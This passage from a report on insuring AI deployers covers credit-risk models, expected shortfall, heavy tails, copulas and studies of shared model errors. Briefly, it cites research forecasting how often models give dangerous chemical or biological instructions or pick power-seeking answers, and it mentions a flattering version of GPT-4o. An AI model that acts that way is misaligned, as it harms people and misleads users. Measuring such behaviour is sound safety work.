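Setting r to about 0.31 produces a failure correlation of 0.05, so the standard deviation is again $22 million. When Y is at its middle value, about 25 of the 10,000 deployers fail and the loss is $2.5 million, a quarter of the average. Most years fall below the average because a few very large losses raise it. At a value of Y bad enough to occur once in a hundred years, about 1,090 deployers fail and the loss is $109 million. Deployers' individual luck changes that loss by only about $3 million. At a once-in-a-thousand-years value, the loss is about $237 million.

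The total loss does not follow a bell curve, even though the formulas use one. In one of Vasicek's examples, with r = 0.4 and a 1% chance of default, a lender that wants to survive 99.9% of years needs enough capital to cover a loss 11 standard deviations above the mean. If the loss followed a bell curve, 3.1 standard deviations would be enough.

A correlation taken from this literature may not be the one that belongs in the variance formula. Vasicek's correlation is between the underlying scores, and the correlation between the defaults themselves is much lower. When each deployer has a 1% chance of failure, a score correlation of 0.4 corresponds to a failure correlation of about 0.08. Putting 0.4 into the formula would give a standard deviation of $63 million for the 10,000 deployers instead of the correct $28 million.

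The model's other weakness is that it assumes a single factor. Gordy calls this assumption "empirically untenable" because lenders are exposed to regions and industries that don't rise and fall together. Deployers likewise depend on several developers, cloud companies and courts. With two factors, the risk that one more deployer adds depends on which factor the others already depend on, so nobody can calculate it from that deployer alone. Vasicek, however, simulated an actual bank's portfolio with fourteen common factors and found that his one-factor formula still fitted the tail reasonably well, though he was comparing the formula with another model, not with recorded losses.

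The correlation may not be constant either. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies the same equations to AI agents voting on proposals, and allows for them to err together more often on bad proposals than on good ones.

### Two measures of a bad year

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a population has only a stated small probability of exceeding. The 99% VaR for a year is the smallest amount that covers the loss in at least 99 years out of 100. Banks commonly use VaR to decide how much capital to hold. Gordy points out that it does not show how large the loss is once that capital has run out.

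Expected shortfall, or ES, is the average loss in the worst stated share of outcomes. At 99% it averages over the worst 1% of years. Formally, for a level τ (tau) such as 0.99, it averages the VaR at every level from τ up to 1:

ES at level τ = 1/(1 − τ) × the integral of VaR at level u, for u from τ to 1.

VaR and expected shortfall can disagree about whether pooling reduces risk. Suppose two independent deployers each have a 0.9% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. Each one's 99% VaR is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one of them has a loss is 1.8%, so their joint VaR is $100,000. Measured by VaR, pooling therefore increases risk. Their 99% expected shortfalls are $90,000 each and about $101,000 jointly, which is well below the sum of $180,000, so pooling reduces risk by that measure.

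*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) aims to rule out this behaviour. It proposes four properties that a sound measure should have and calls measures with all four coherent. A portfolio that always loses more must count as riskier, doubling every position must double the risk, and adding a sum of safe cash must reduce the risk by that sum. The fourth property, subadditivity, requires that the risk of two portfolios together never exceed the sum of their separate risks. A merger by itself creates no new losses, so a measure that assigns it extra risk gives firms a reason to split up on paper. Expected shortfall satisfies subadditivity, but VaR does not.

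*Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?*, a reply from the actuarial literature, raises a reasonable objection to the fourth property, subadditivity. It shows that the property can let a merger increase the loss that capital leaves uncovered, because the merged firm may hold less capital than its two parts did, and the reduction can be larger than diversification justifies. This matters to regulators and anyone else who must pay what the firm cannot. For a fault that hits thousands of deployers, though, the more urgent problem is that VaR can miss it altogether.

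### The part that pooling cannot remove

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a result about exactly this case. The two work at the US Federal Reserve and write about a fleet of AI agents on one foundation model, but the algebra is the same for deployers. Their Theorem 2.4 assumes that deployer k's loss in a period is

Lₖ = aₖMB + ξₖ.

- B is 1 if a shared event happens, which has probability pₛ, and 0 if it doesn't.
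- M is the size of the shock, a fixed positive amount.
- aₖ is the deployer's exposure to the shock. Exposures may differ, but their average must approach 1 as the number of deployers grows.
- ξₖ (xi) is the deployer's separate loss. These losses are independent of each other and of B. They all follow the same distribution, with mean μ and a finite variance.

The theorem also requires the event to be rare enough to fit inside the tail under study, so pₛ may be at most 1 − τ. Under these conditions, as the number of deployers grows without limit, the expected shortfall of the average loss per deployer tends to

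M·pₛ/(1 − τ) + μ.

The mean loss per deployer is M·pₛ + μ. The expected shortfall exceeds the mean by M·pₛ·τ/(1 − τ), and the two are equal only if the shared event can never happen.

The proof takes five steps:

1. Average the losses over all deployers. The result is MB times the average exposure, plus the average of the separate losses.
2. As the number of deployers grows, the average exposure approaches 1 and, by the law of large numbers, the average separate loss approaches μ. The average loss therefore approaches MB + μ, which has just two possible values, μ in an ordinary year and M + μ in an event year.
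3. If two uncertain losses differ by some amount on average, their expected shortfalls differ by at most that amount divided by 1 − τ. The finite variance makes the gap in step 2 shrink to zero on average, so the expected shortfalls converge as well.
4. Adding a constant to a loss adds the same constant to its expected shortfall, and multiplying a loss by M multiplies its expected shortfall by M. What remains to find is the expected shortfall of B.
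5. Because pₛ is at most 1 − τ, the worst 1 − τ share of outcomes contains every event. The average of B over that share is pₛ/(1 − τ).

If the event's probability is above the theorem's limit, the worst outcomes are all years in which the event occurs, and the expected shortfall per deployer is M + μ.

Suppose the 1% yearly risk that each of the 10,000 deployers faces has two sources. A shared event with a yearly probability of 0.1% costs every deployer $100,000, and each deployer also has a separate 0.9% chance of losing $100,000. The mean loss per deployer is $100 + $900 = $1,000, so the mean total is still $10 million a year.

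In 999 years out of 1,000, there is no shared event and about 90 deployers fail, give or take 9. The 99% VaR is about $11 million, compared with about $12 million if all of the risk were separate. Moving a tenth of the risk into an event that hits every deployer at once lowers the VaR, because the event is too rare to affect the 99% threshold and slightly less separate risk remains.

The shared fault does raise the expected shortfall. The theorem gives $100,000 × 0.001/0.01 + $900 = $10,900 per deployer, or $109 million in total. The exact figure for 10,000 deployers is slightly higher, about $111 million, because their separate risks do not average out completely. If all of the risk were separate, the expected shortfall would be about $13 million.

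The loss of about $110 million in this example is an average over the worst 1% of years, and no single year produces a loss of that size. A tenth of those years are event years, which cost just over $1 billion, and the rest are bad ordinary years, which cost nearly $12 million. Raising the VaR threshold far enough also captures the event, but the result is then very sensitive to the threshold chosen. The 99.8% VaR is about $12 million and the 99.95% VaR is about $1 billion.

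Nagaraj and Lee checked the formula by simulating 400,000 periods for fleets of up to 2,048 agents, with a 3% chance of a shared event. The simulated shortfall settled at 0.752 in their units, compared with a predicted 0.750, and the mean was 0.18. This confirms the algebra, but it isn't evidence that real deployers face such an event, because the simulation assumes one.

The theorem is closely related to the banking results, and Nagaraj and Lee present it that way. It uses a single-factor model whose factor has two states, one of them very bad. As in the banking results, the law of large numbers averages out individual luck but not the shared factor.

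### The same correlation with a different worst year

The split example has a pairwise correlation of about 0.10. This correlation and the 1% average failure rate are not enough to determine how large the total loss can get.

Suppose instead that a shared fault occurs one year in eleven and causes 1,100 randomly chosen deployers to fail. In the other ten years, no deployer fails. Each deployer's yearly chance of failure is 1/11 × 11% = 1%, as before. The chance that two particular deployers both fail is about 11 in 10,000, which again gives a correlation of about 0.10.

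| | Rare event that hits everyone | Frequent event that hits 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Pairwise correlation | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | $32 million | $32 million |
| Typical year | $9 million | nothing |
| 99% value at risk | about $11 million | $110 million |
| 99% expected shortfall | about $111 million | $110 million |
| 99.9% expected shortfall | about $1 billion | $110 million |

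In the second population, a fault always affects exactly 1,100 deployers, so a loss at every deployer is impossible. If each deployer instead had an independent 11% chance of a loss in a fault year, a loss at every deployer would be possible but too improbable to plan for. The second population's 99% VaR is ten times the first's, but its 99.9% expected shortfall is only about one ninth of the first's. Their 99% expected shortfalls are almost equal, which is a coincidence of these numbers. Vasicek's model with the same failure rate and correlation gives a different 99% expected shortfall, roughly $250 million.

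*Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) describes every possible distribution of the number of defaults for a given default probability and correlation. It assumes that borrowers are interchangeable, so swapping any two leaves the odds unchanged. Every such distribution is a weighted mixture of extreme ones, each of which allows at most three different numbers of defaults. The population that loses either no deployers or 1,100 has one of these extreme distributions. The highest and lowest possible VaR always occur at such extremes, so a modeller can calculate how wrong a model's VaR could be even when its default probability and correlation are right.

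This limits what an insurer can learn from a measured correlation. Frey and McNeil found the same problem in credit models, where small changes in the assumed form of dependence can greatly change the tail of the losses, and there is little good data for choosing between the forms. An insurer can at least make the choice explicit by using a copula, a function that specifies the form of dependence separately from each party's own risk.

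### How the result changes with its assumptions

The theorem allows unequal exposures, but the worked example assumes every deployer loses the same amount in the same event. Recorded faults rarely affect every deployer equally. Anthropic's routing error in 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, whereas OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o reached everyone who used it. Trout and colleagues note that most companies building applications keep a backup with another provider, which would protect them from much of an outage.

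Another theorem by Nagaraj and Lee, meant for irreversible harm, covers the case where only part of the fleet is exposed and an exposed agent fails only with some probability. If the rare event reaches 20% of the deployers and causes a loss at half of those, the 99% expected shortfall drops from $109 million to about $19 million, which is still twice the mean. The share of deployers that a fault reaches therefore matters as much as the probability of the fault. That share is especially uncertain when businesses adapt the model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* proposes comparing insurers' errors before and after each has trained the shared model on its own claims, to see how much of the dependence remains.

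Differences in size among deployers also widen the spread of the total loss. Vasicek shows that individual luck averages out only if the sum of the squared shares of the portfolio approaches zero, so that no small group of loans dominates it. If one of the 10,000 deployers accounts for a tenth of all the money at stake, the standard deviation is about $10 million even when every failure is independent. That one firm has the same effect on the spread as a correlation of 0.01 among all the deployers. The bank portfolio that Vasicek simulated had 479 loans, the largest of them 8.7% of the total, and was about as concentrated as 26 equal loans.

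The theorem assumes a fixed shock size, M. Leung and colleagues observe that insurers can relate hurricane damage to a physical measure of the storm's strength, while the failure of a shared model has no obvious scale of severity, so the value of M is a guess. This matters less at the 99% level, because all the events lie inside the worst 1% of years and only the average shock size enters the formula. If half of the events cost each deployer $20,000 and the other half $180,000, the expected shortfall is still $109 million. But the average over the worst 0.05% of years rises from about $1 billion to about $1.8 billion, because that share now consists only of the larger events. For a heavy-tailed shock, one whose rare large values dominate the average, even the 99% figure would be hard to estimate.

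The basic theorem assumes that no deployer reacts to its loss in a way that affects the others. In practice, a firm can reduce its own exposure by switching to manual work or a backup, but reactions can also make losses worse. Nagaraj and Lee model the harmful kind by letting each agent's harm rise with the average harm of the rest. If every dollar of average loss elsewhere adds λ (lambda) dollars to a deployer's own loss, the mean and the expected shortfall both grow by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.2, the $109 million becomes about $136 million. Without a shared event, a constant λ raises the average loss but does not create a tail in a large population. Contagion that grows stronger in bad times can create one.

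Nagaraj and Lee call all their numerical values illustrative and regard estimating the shared risk as a largely unsolved problem. In *A Generalized Single Factor Model of Portfolio Credit Risk*, Kupiec describes a standard credit model that takes the probability of default as fixed and known. Banks can at least use past defaults to estimate this probability, but there may have been only one case, or none, of a fault that affects a whole population of deployers.

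Uncertainty about the ordinary failure rate widens the spread of the total loss even without a shared fault. If the rate for all 10,000 deployers is either 0.5% or 1.5%, and nobody knows which, then from an insurer's point of view next year's failures have a correlation of about 0.0025. This raises the standard deviation of the total loss from $1 million to $5 million.

The probability of the shared event matters far more, because the expected shortfall rises almost in proportion to it. With the other numbers unchanged, a yearly probability of 0.01% gives a shortfall of about $19 million, 0.1% gives $109 million, and 1% gives about $1 billion. Ten years without an event would barely help to choose among these probabilities, since such a record has a 99.9% chance under the lowest and a 90% chance under the highest. Nagaraj and Lee recommend asking experts for a range of values and testing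 how the result changes across it. They advise against treating the framework as a calibrated forecast.

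## What changes when losses are heavy-tailed or extremes arrive together?

In the examples so far, every failing deployer lost $100,000. Actual losses differ in size, and a few may be thousands of times larger than the rest. Large losses at different deployers may also come in the same year, which is a separate problem. Either problem can occur without the other. One firm's agent might wipe out a customer database while other deployers run normally, or a long outage might cost 10,000 firms a modest sum each.

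### When one loss outweighs the rest

A loss distribution has a heavy tail if very large losses are rare but common enough to dominate the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, or power law. If m is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss X exceeds some larger amount x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α.

The exponent α (alpha) is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail.

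With m = $10,000 and α = 1, one loss in ten exceeds $100,000, one in a hundred exceeds $1 million, and one in a thousand exceeds $10 million. Because losses ten times larger are ten times rarer, each tenfold band of losses adds the same amount to the expected loss. Losses between $10,000 and $100,000 add about $23,000, as do losses between $100,000 and $1 million, and so does every tenfold band above them. There are infinitely many bands, so the mean is infinite.

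| Tail index α | A loss ten times larger is rarer by a factor of | Each tenfold band adds, compared with the band below | Mean loss if the smallest is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | a tenth as much | $20,000 |
| 1.5 | 32 | about a third as much | $30,000 |
| 1 | 10 | the same | infinite |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 times as much | infinite |

Among 10,000 independent losses with a tail index of 1, the total is typically about $1.1 billion and the largest single loss about $140 million, so one deployer accounts for roughly an eighth of the total. With a tail index of 0.5, the total averages about twice the largest loss, even in a very large population.

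An infinite mean is an idealisation, because no firm can lose more than it owns. It describes losses whose recorded average keeps climbing as the record gets longer. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, list nuclear accidents, fraud and banks' operational losses among the risks researchers have modelled this way. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, expect heavy tails in advanced AI too, but describe the data as sparse. Deployers' loss records are too short to estimate a tail index.

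### When pooling raises the risk

Suppose two firms with independent losses agree to split the total equally. Each firm then shares in large losses more often but pays only half of each one. With a tail index of 1 or less, the higher frequency outweighs the smaller size. Chen, Embrechts and Wang prove that each firm's share of the pool is then more likely than its own loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum loss.

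The proof for two firms and an index of 1 is short. Measure losses in units of the smallest loss, so that every loss is at least 1. A firm on its own has a 1/x chance of a loss of at least x. In the pool, its share reaches x whenever either loss is at least 2x − 1, because the other loss is at least 1. Each loss has a 1/(2x − 1) chance of being that large, so the chance that at least one of them is comes to

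2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)².

This is more than 1/x whenever x is above 1, because x(4x − 3) exceeds (2x − 1)² by x − 1. Two medium-sized losses can also add up to 2x, which widens the gap. Chen and colleagues extend the result to heavier tails and, by induction, to any number of firms.

If the smallest loss is $10,000, a firm on its own has a 10% chance of bearing at least $100,000. In a pool of two, the chance is 11.5%. In a pool of 10,000, it is well over half, because the average loss is typically about $110,000.

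Expected shortfall handled the earlier examples better than value at risk, but it doesn't help here because it is infinite at every level. Value at risk stays finite and rises with pooling. The theorem also covers losses that occur only after some trigger, even if every firm has the same trigger. The sizes of the losses can be independent or negatively dependent (roughly, a small loss at one firm makes small losses at the others less likely). The same mathematics favours pooling for gains, such as profits from research. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) points out that pooling is better or worse depending on whether the sums are gains or losses, whatever the holder's attitude to risk.

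The usual advice to diversify applies again when losses have a finite mean, at least if they are independent. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) notes that diversification makes the total of such losses less spread out. But the pool may have to be enormous. If each loss in the example is capped at $1 billion, the mean is about $125,000, and the pool needs about 130,000 members to bring the standard deviation of each member's share down to a tenth of the mean. With a cap of $1 million, about 530 members are enough. A limit on each policy can therefore make a heavy-tailed risk insurable, but the deployer still bears any loss above the limit.

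Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) show in *Non-diversification traps in markets for catastrophic risk* that when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers can go bankrupt, sharing risk among a few insurers may leave each of them worse off, even though sharing it among many would leave all of them better off. Each insurer may then have good reason to refuse cover that the market as a whole could have provided.

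### Estimating losses larger than any on record

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events beyond the range of the data. Its peaks-over-threshold method has four steps:

1. Choose a high threshold u and keep only the losses above it.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, the amounts by which those losses exceed u. In this distribution, the chance that an excess is larger than y is (1 + ky/σ)^(−1/k), where σ (sigma) sets the scale and k the shape.
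3. Extrapolate. The chance of a loss above x is the share of all losses above u, multiplied by the formula in step 2 with y = x − u.
4. Repeat with other thresholds and check that k hardly changes.

The method works because, for a broad class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow this form, whatever the distribution of smaller losses. A positive k means a power-law tail with index 1/k, so the mean is infinite if k is 1 or more. A k of zero means an exponential tail, and a negative k means that losses have an upper limit. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that lowering the threshold provides more data, but the data may no longer follow the formula.

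Suppose an insurer has 10,000 recorded losses, of which 100 exceed $100,000, and the fit gives σ = $100,000 and k = 0.5. The estimated chance that a loss exceeds $10 million is then about 1 in 255,000. But with 100 excesses the standard error of k is 0.15, so values from 0.2 to 0.8 are plausible. If σ is unchanged, the chance is about 1 in 390 million at k = 0.2 and about 1 in 24,000 at k = 0.8.

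More data helps, but it doesn't remove every source of error. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) fitted the tails of toxicity scores for text written by four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise k from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fits passed a standard statistical test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

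In the larger sample, many of the worst texts from one model scored just below 1, the maximum toxicity score. The fits suggested very heavy tails, with k between 0.9 and 1.2, but after Zhou moved the scores to an unbounded scale, k was close to zero or slightly negative. Even then, the fits showed a difference between two models at only one of the five thresholds. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 in k takes at least 1,570 excesses for each model, far more than the number of large losses AI deployers have on record.

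### Forecasting a model's rarest outputs

Extreme value methods suit a model's outputs better than losses, because researchers can produce outputs in bulk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to predict how a model would respond to the worst prompt in a much larger deployment. They gave each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a certain behaviour. A prompt that has never produced a bad answer may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, so the test is informative even before a bad answer appears.

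Among the highest elicitation probabilities, the exponent tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has halved. If it keeps halving, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 has 10⁻¹. The method converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, and extends a straight line through them.

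For the main test, a model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how bad the worst response to 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be, for several versions of Anthropic's Claude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Most of these experiments measured the probability that Claude would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

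The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same source. Even then, a small sample may miss a rare kind of prompt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real chatbot prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the answer began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested.

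In one of their constructed examples, specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until its worst failures fall on the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60.

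Other work in 2026 improved the measurements. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweighted the results, which took a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary testing. They could predict the worst case among unseen prompts, but the test and deployment prompts were all rewordings of the same 309 questions. Rewording a question sometimes changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one deployer may not hold for another. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also found that tail probabilities depend heavily on the choice of prompts, and they warn against reading their figures as rates in actual use.

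In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replayed past ChatGPT conversations with new models. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, though the largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. They also left out API and enterprise traffic, which would include most deployers' requests.

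None of these forecasts gives the joint loss across deployers, because a failure rate contains no information about timing. If 10,000 deployers each send 1,000 requests a day to a model that fails once in 10 million requests, there will be one failure a day on average, or about 1,000 in 1,000 days. The rate is the same whether those failures are scattered, each causing a small loss at one firm, or all happen on one day, when a new tax form reaches 1,000 deployers and the model misreads it at every one. A study of outputs also can't detect an outage or a forced withdrawal, because the model then produces no outputs.

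Jones and colleagues came closest to studying a population of deployers, in an experiment with 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to an application. They forecast the share of system prompts under which the model would choose a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer to a test question, with an average error of a little over one order of magnitude. If every deployer received that question on the same day, the share of prompts producing such an answer would be the share of deployers affected. But deployers receive different questions, and their losses depend on what they do with the answers.

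### When extremes arrive together

Banks and insurers often describe joint losses with a copula. To build one, a modeller replaces each loss with its rank in that deployer's own distribution, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. The copula C is the joint distribution of the ranks. If F₁ and F₂ are the separate loss distributions of two deployers, the chance that the first loses at most x and the second at most y is

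C(F₁(x), F₂(y)).

The modeller can therefore decide how heavy each tail is in one step and how the losses move together in another. The separate loss records provide no information about how the losses move together.

Tail dependence measures how strongly extremes coincide. It is the chance that one deployer's loss is in its own worst q share of outcomes, given that the other's is, as q shrinks towards zero. Three common copulas give very different answers:

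- The *Gaussian* copula takes its ranks from correlated bell curves, as the single-factor model in the previous section does. Its tail dependence is zero for any correlation below 1, so the most extreme losses behave almost as if they were independent.
- The *Student t* copula starts with the same bell-curve scores, but each year it multiplies everybody's score by one shared random number. An unusually large multiplier pushes many deployers to an extreme together. With correlation r and ν (nu) degrees of freedom, the tail dependence is 2T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − r)/(1 + r))), where T is the cumulative Student t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. A smaller ν makes large multipliers more common.
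- The *Clayton* copula, C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), ties low ranks together much more tightly than high ones. For losses, the modeller turns it upside down so that the large values coincide. Its tail dependence is 2^(−1/θ).

A simple common-shock model doesn't need such a formula. For example, suppose a shared event has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year and causes every deployer the same loss, which is larger than any ordinary loss. In other years, the deployers' losses are independent.

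| Chance that a second deployer is in its worst share of years, given that the first is | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% | Worst 0.01% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, r = 0.5 | 13% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| Student t, r = 0.5, ν = 4 | 29% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| Clayton (upside down), θ = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Common shock | 11% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three copulas in the table have the same overall rank correlation. At the 1% level, the Gaussian copula and the common shock are nearly indistinguishable. At the 0.1% level, the chance of a second extreme loss is 5% under the Gaussian copula and 100% under the common shock. Someone who chose the Gaussian copula because it matched the bad years on record would badly underestimate losses in the very worst year.

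Zero correlation doesn't guarantee safety either. Consider a case where the 10,000 deployers have a Student t copula with r = 0 and ν = 4, and each has a 1% annual chance of failing and losing $100,000. About three fail in a typical year, but about 2,860 fail in the worst year out of a thousand, costing $286 million. If failures were independent, that year would cost about $13 million. The difference comes entirely from the random multiplier that all the deployers' scores share, which the correlation between scores doesn't measure.

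### The Gaussian copula before 2008

In *On Default Correlation* (2000), David Li of the RiskMetrics Group proposed using copulas to price the risk of joint defaults. Banks were then selling collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool the payments from many loans or bonds and divide them into tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after a large part of the pool has defaulted. The value of the senior tranche therefore depends mostly on how likely the borrowers are to default together.

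Li's method estimated each borrower's chance of default over time from market prices and combined these chances with a Gaussian copula. In the simplest version, one correlation applied to every pair of borrowers. Calculations were fast and traders could quote a correlation as they would a price, so banks made the method their standard. Rating agencies used related models. Many of the CDOs at the centre of the crisis held tranches of mortgage pools instead of company bonds, and all the pools depended on American house prices. When house prices fell across the country, mortgages defaulted together and many tranches with the highest rating lost heavily.

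Vasicek's formula from the previous section, which assumes a Gaussian copula, shows how fragile the senior tranche was. Suppose the tranche loses money only if more than 20% of the pool defaults.

| | Score correlation 0.1 | Score correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability 5% | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| Default probability 10% | 6.3% | 15% |

The table gives the chance that the senior tranche loses anything. Doubling the default probability raises that chance about seventeenfold at the lower correlation, and tripling the correlation raises it about twelvefold at the lower default probability. These figures are illustrative, but input errors of this size would have been enough to turn a very safe investment into a poor one, even if the copula was correct.

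Critics blame the formula for having no tail dependence and for reducing thousands of relationships to one number. Traders also had a warning that the model was wrong, because they needed different correlations to match the prices of different tranches of the same pool, when a correct model would have needed only one.

Defenders reply that specialists knew all this. Donnelly and Embrechts made that case in *The devil is in the tails* (2010), and the dates support them, since Frey and McNeil had warned about the form of dependence in 2003. On this view, the mathematics was sound but misused. The inputs came from years of rising house prices, and banks and agencies profited from optimistic answers.

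The defenders are right about the inputs. A Student t copula with the same low default probabilities would still have underestimated the losses, because it contains no information about house prices. But the formula's convenience was part of the problem. Using a single correlation hid the most important assumption, that house prices would not fall everywhere at once, and much of the market made that assumption because it used the same method.

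### Choosing a model without past catastrophes

Banks misjudged the risk of many loans defaulting together, even though they had long records of defaults and daily prices for protection against them. Insurers of AI deployers have no comparable records or prices. They can't choose between a Gaussian copula and a common-shock model by checking which fits past losses better, because the two differ mainly in what they predict for extreme years, and no such year has happened yet. Using correlations from lending would make the calculation look more precise without making it more accurate.

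An explicit common shock seems a better starting point than a copula. Its probability, its reach and its cost per deployer are separate numbers, and an insurer can check some of them against events. For example, Anthropic's published figures for its routing error give the reach of one fault. It is much harder to identify the kind of incident that would show a Student t copula should have four degrees of freedom instead of eight. Copulas are still useful for testing whether a result holds under a different form of dependence.

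Expected shortfall is subadditive whatever the copula, so the expected shortfall of the total is at most the sum of the separate expected shortfalls. With 10,000 deployers that each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000, the 99% expected shortfall is at most $1 billion. An insurer that could survive that loss doesn't need to estimate tail dependence. The bound holds only if the 1% and the $100,000 are right, and it is useless when the separate losses have infinite means.

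Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, and they recommend structured expert judgement where there are few records. But experts can all miss the same risk, as the banks did. CyberCube and Cyence both judged in 2025 that AI was not yet a single point of failure, though CyberCube has since changed its position. Competing insurers that relied on either firm that year would all have left a shared AI failure out of their estimates.

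## How often do AI systems fail on the same cases?

The last two sections relied on assumptions about how strongly failures are correlated. Researchers have measured two kinds of shared failure. The first is how often businesses that share a model get the same case wrong, which determines how far a single weakness spreads. The second is how often different models get the same case wrong, which determines whether customers of rival developers are also affected. Most published figures are of the second kind, because benchmark results (models' answers to standard test questions) are easy to obtain, unlike deployers' own error records.

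In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 downloadable models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They collected 2.5 million answers and recorded how many powers of ten each was off by. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By the formula for the effective number, 30 answers at the higher correlation are worth 1.10 independent answers, and 30 at the lower are worth 1.65.

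These correlations arise because each model has a typical error on each question, which all its copies share. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted that typical error, the remaining errors of different copies were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03). This is the structure of a single-factor model, with the question as the shared factor. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

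### Deployers that share a model

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with the same training data or model tend to fail the same people. To test it, they divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if failures were independent. For example, if three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three would be expected to fail the same 0.1%. If all three actually fail the same 1%, the measure is 10.

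Bommasani and colleagues used US census records and German credit records to train a separate model for each of several tasks, such as predicting whether somebody has a job or health insurance. They trained one set of models on the same people's records and another on different people's records from the same population. As predicted, the models trained on the same people generally had more shared failures, even though individual error rates were nearly identical in the two sets.

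The results for shared foundation models were mixed. In the image tests, the systems had to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings or a necklace. Bommasani and colleagues built them in three ways:

- *From scratch*, with no foundation model.
- By *probing*, which leaves a foundation model (here CLIP) unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output.
- By *fine-tuning*, which adjusts all of the foundation model's parameters.

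The systems built from scratch shared the most failures, followed by probing and then fine-tuning. The hypothesis had predicted the most for probing and the fewest for systems built from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the systems built from scratch all picked up quirks of the one small photograph collection they learned from, and that CLIP's much broader training protected the others.

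In the language tests, probing again produced the most overlap. Full fine-tuning produced about as much overlap as a light method that leaves 99.92% of the parameters unchanged, so the number of shared parameters is a poor predictor of shared failures. Fine-tuning led to less overlap than probing for both images and text, which is useful for deployers to know. But the systems in each test did different jobs, and the foundation models were far smaller than those that businesses now rent.

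*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes coursework that more closely resembles deployment. In it, 53 graduate students each wrote prompts for models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family and put every assigned question to a model 50 times. The questions came from a mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ding counted a model as confidently wrong on a question if at least 80% of its answers agreed and at most 30% were right. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 50% of the science questions for at least one student, and on 28% for every student who tried them. So more than half of the science questions that produced a confident error for at least one student did so for every student who tried them, despite differences in their prompts.

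That fraction is probably too high as an estimate for deployers. On average only 2.5 students tried each question with a given model, so "everybody" is a very small group. The students took the same course and may have exchanged code, and some of the questions appear to have had wrong answer keys.

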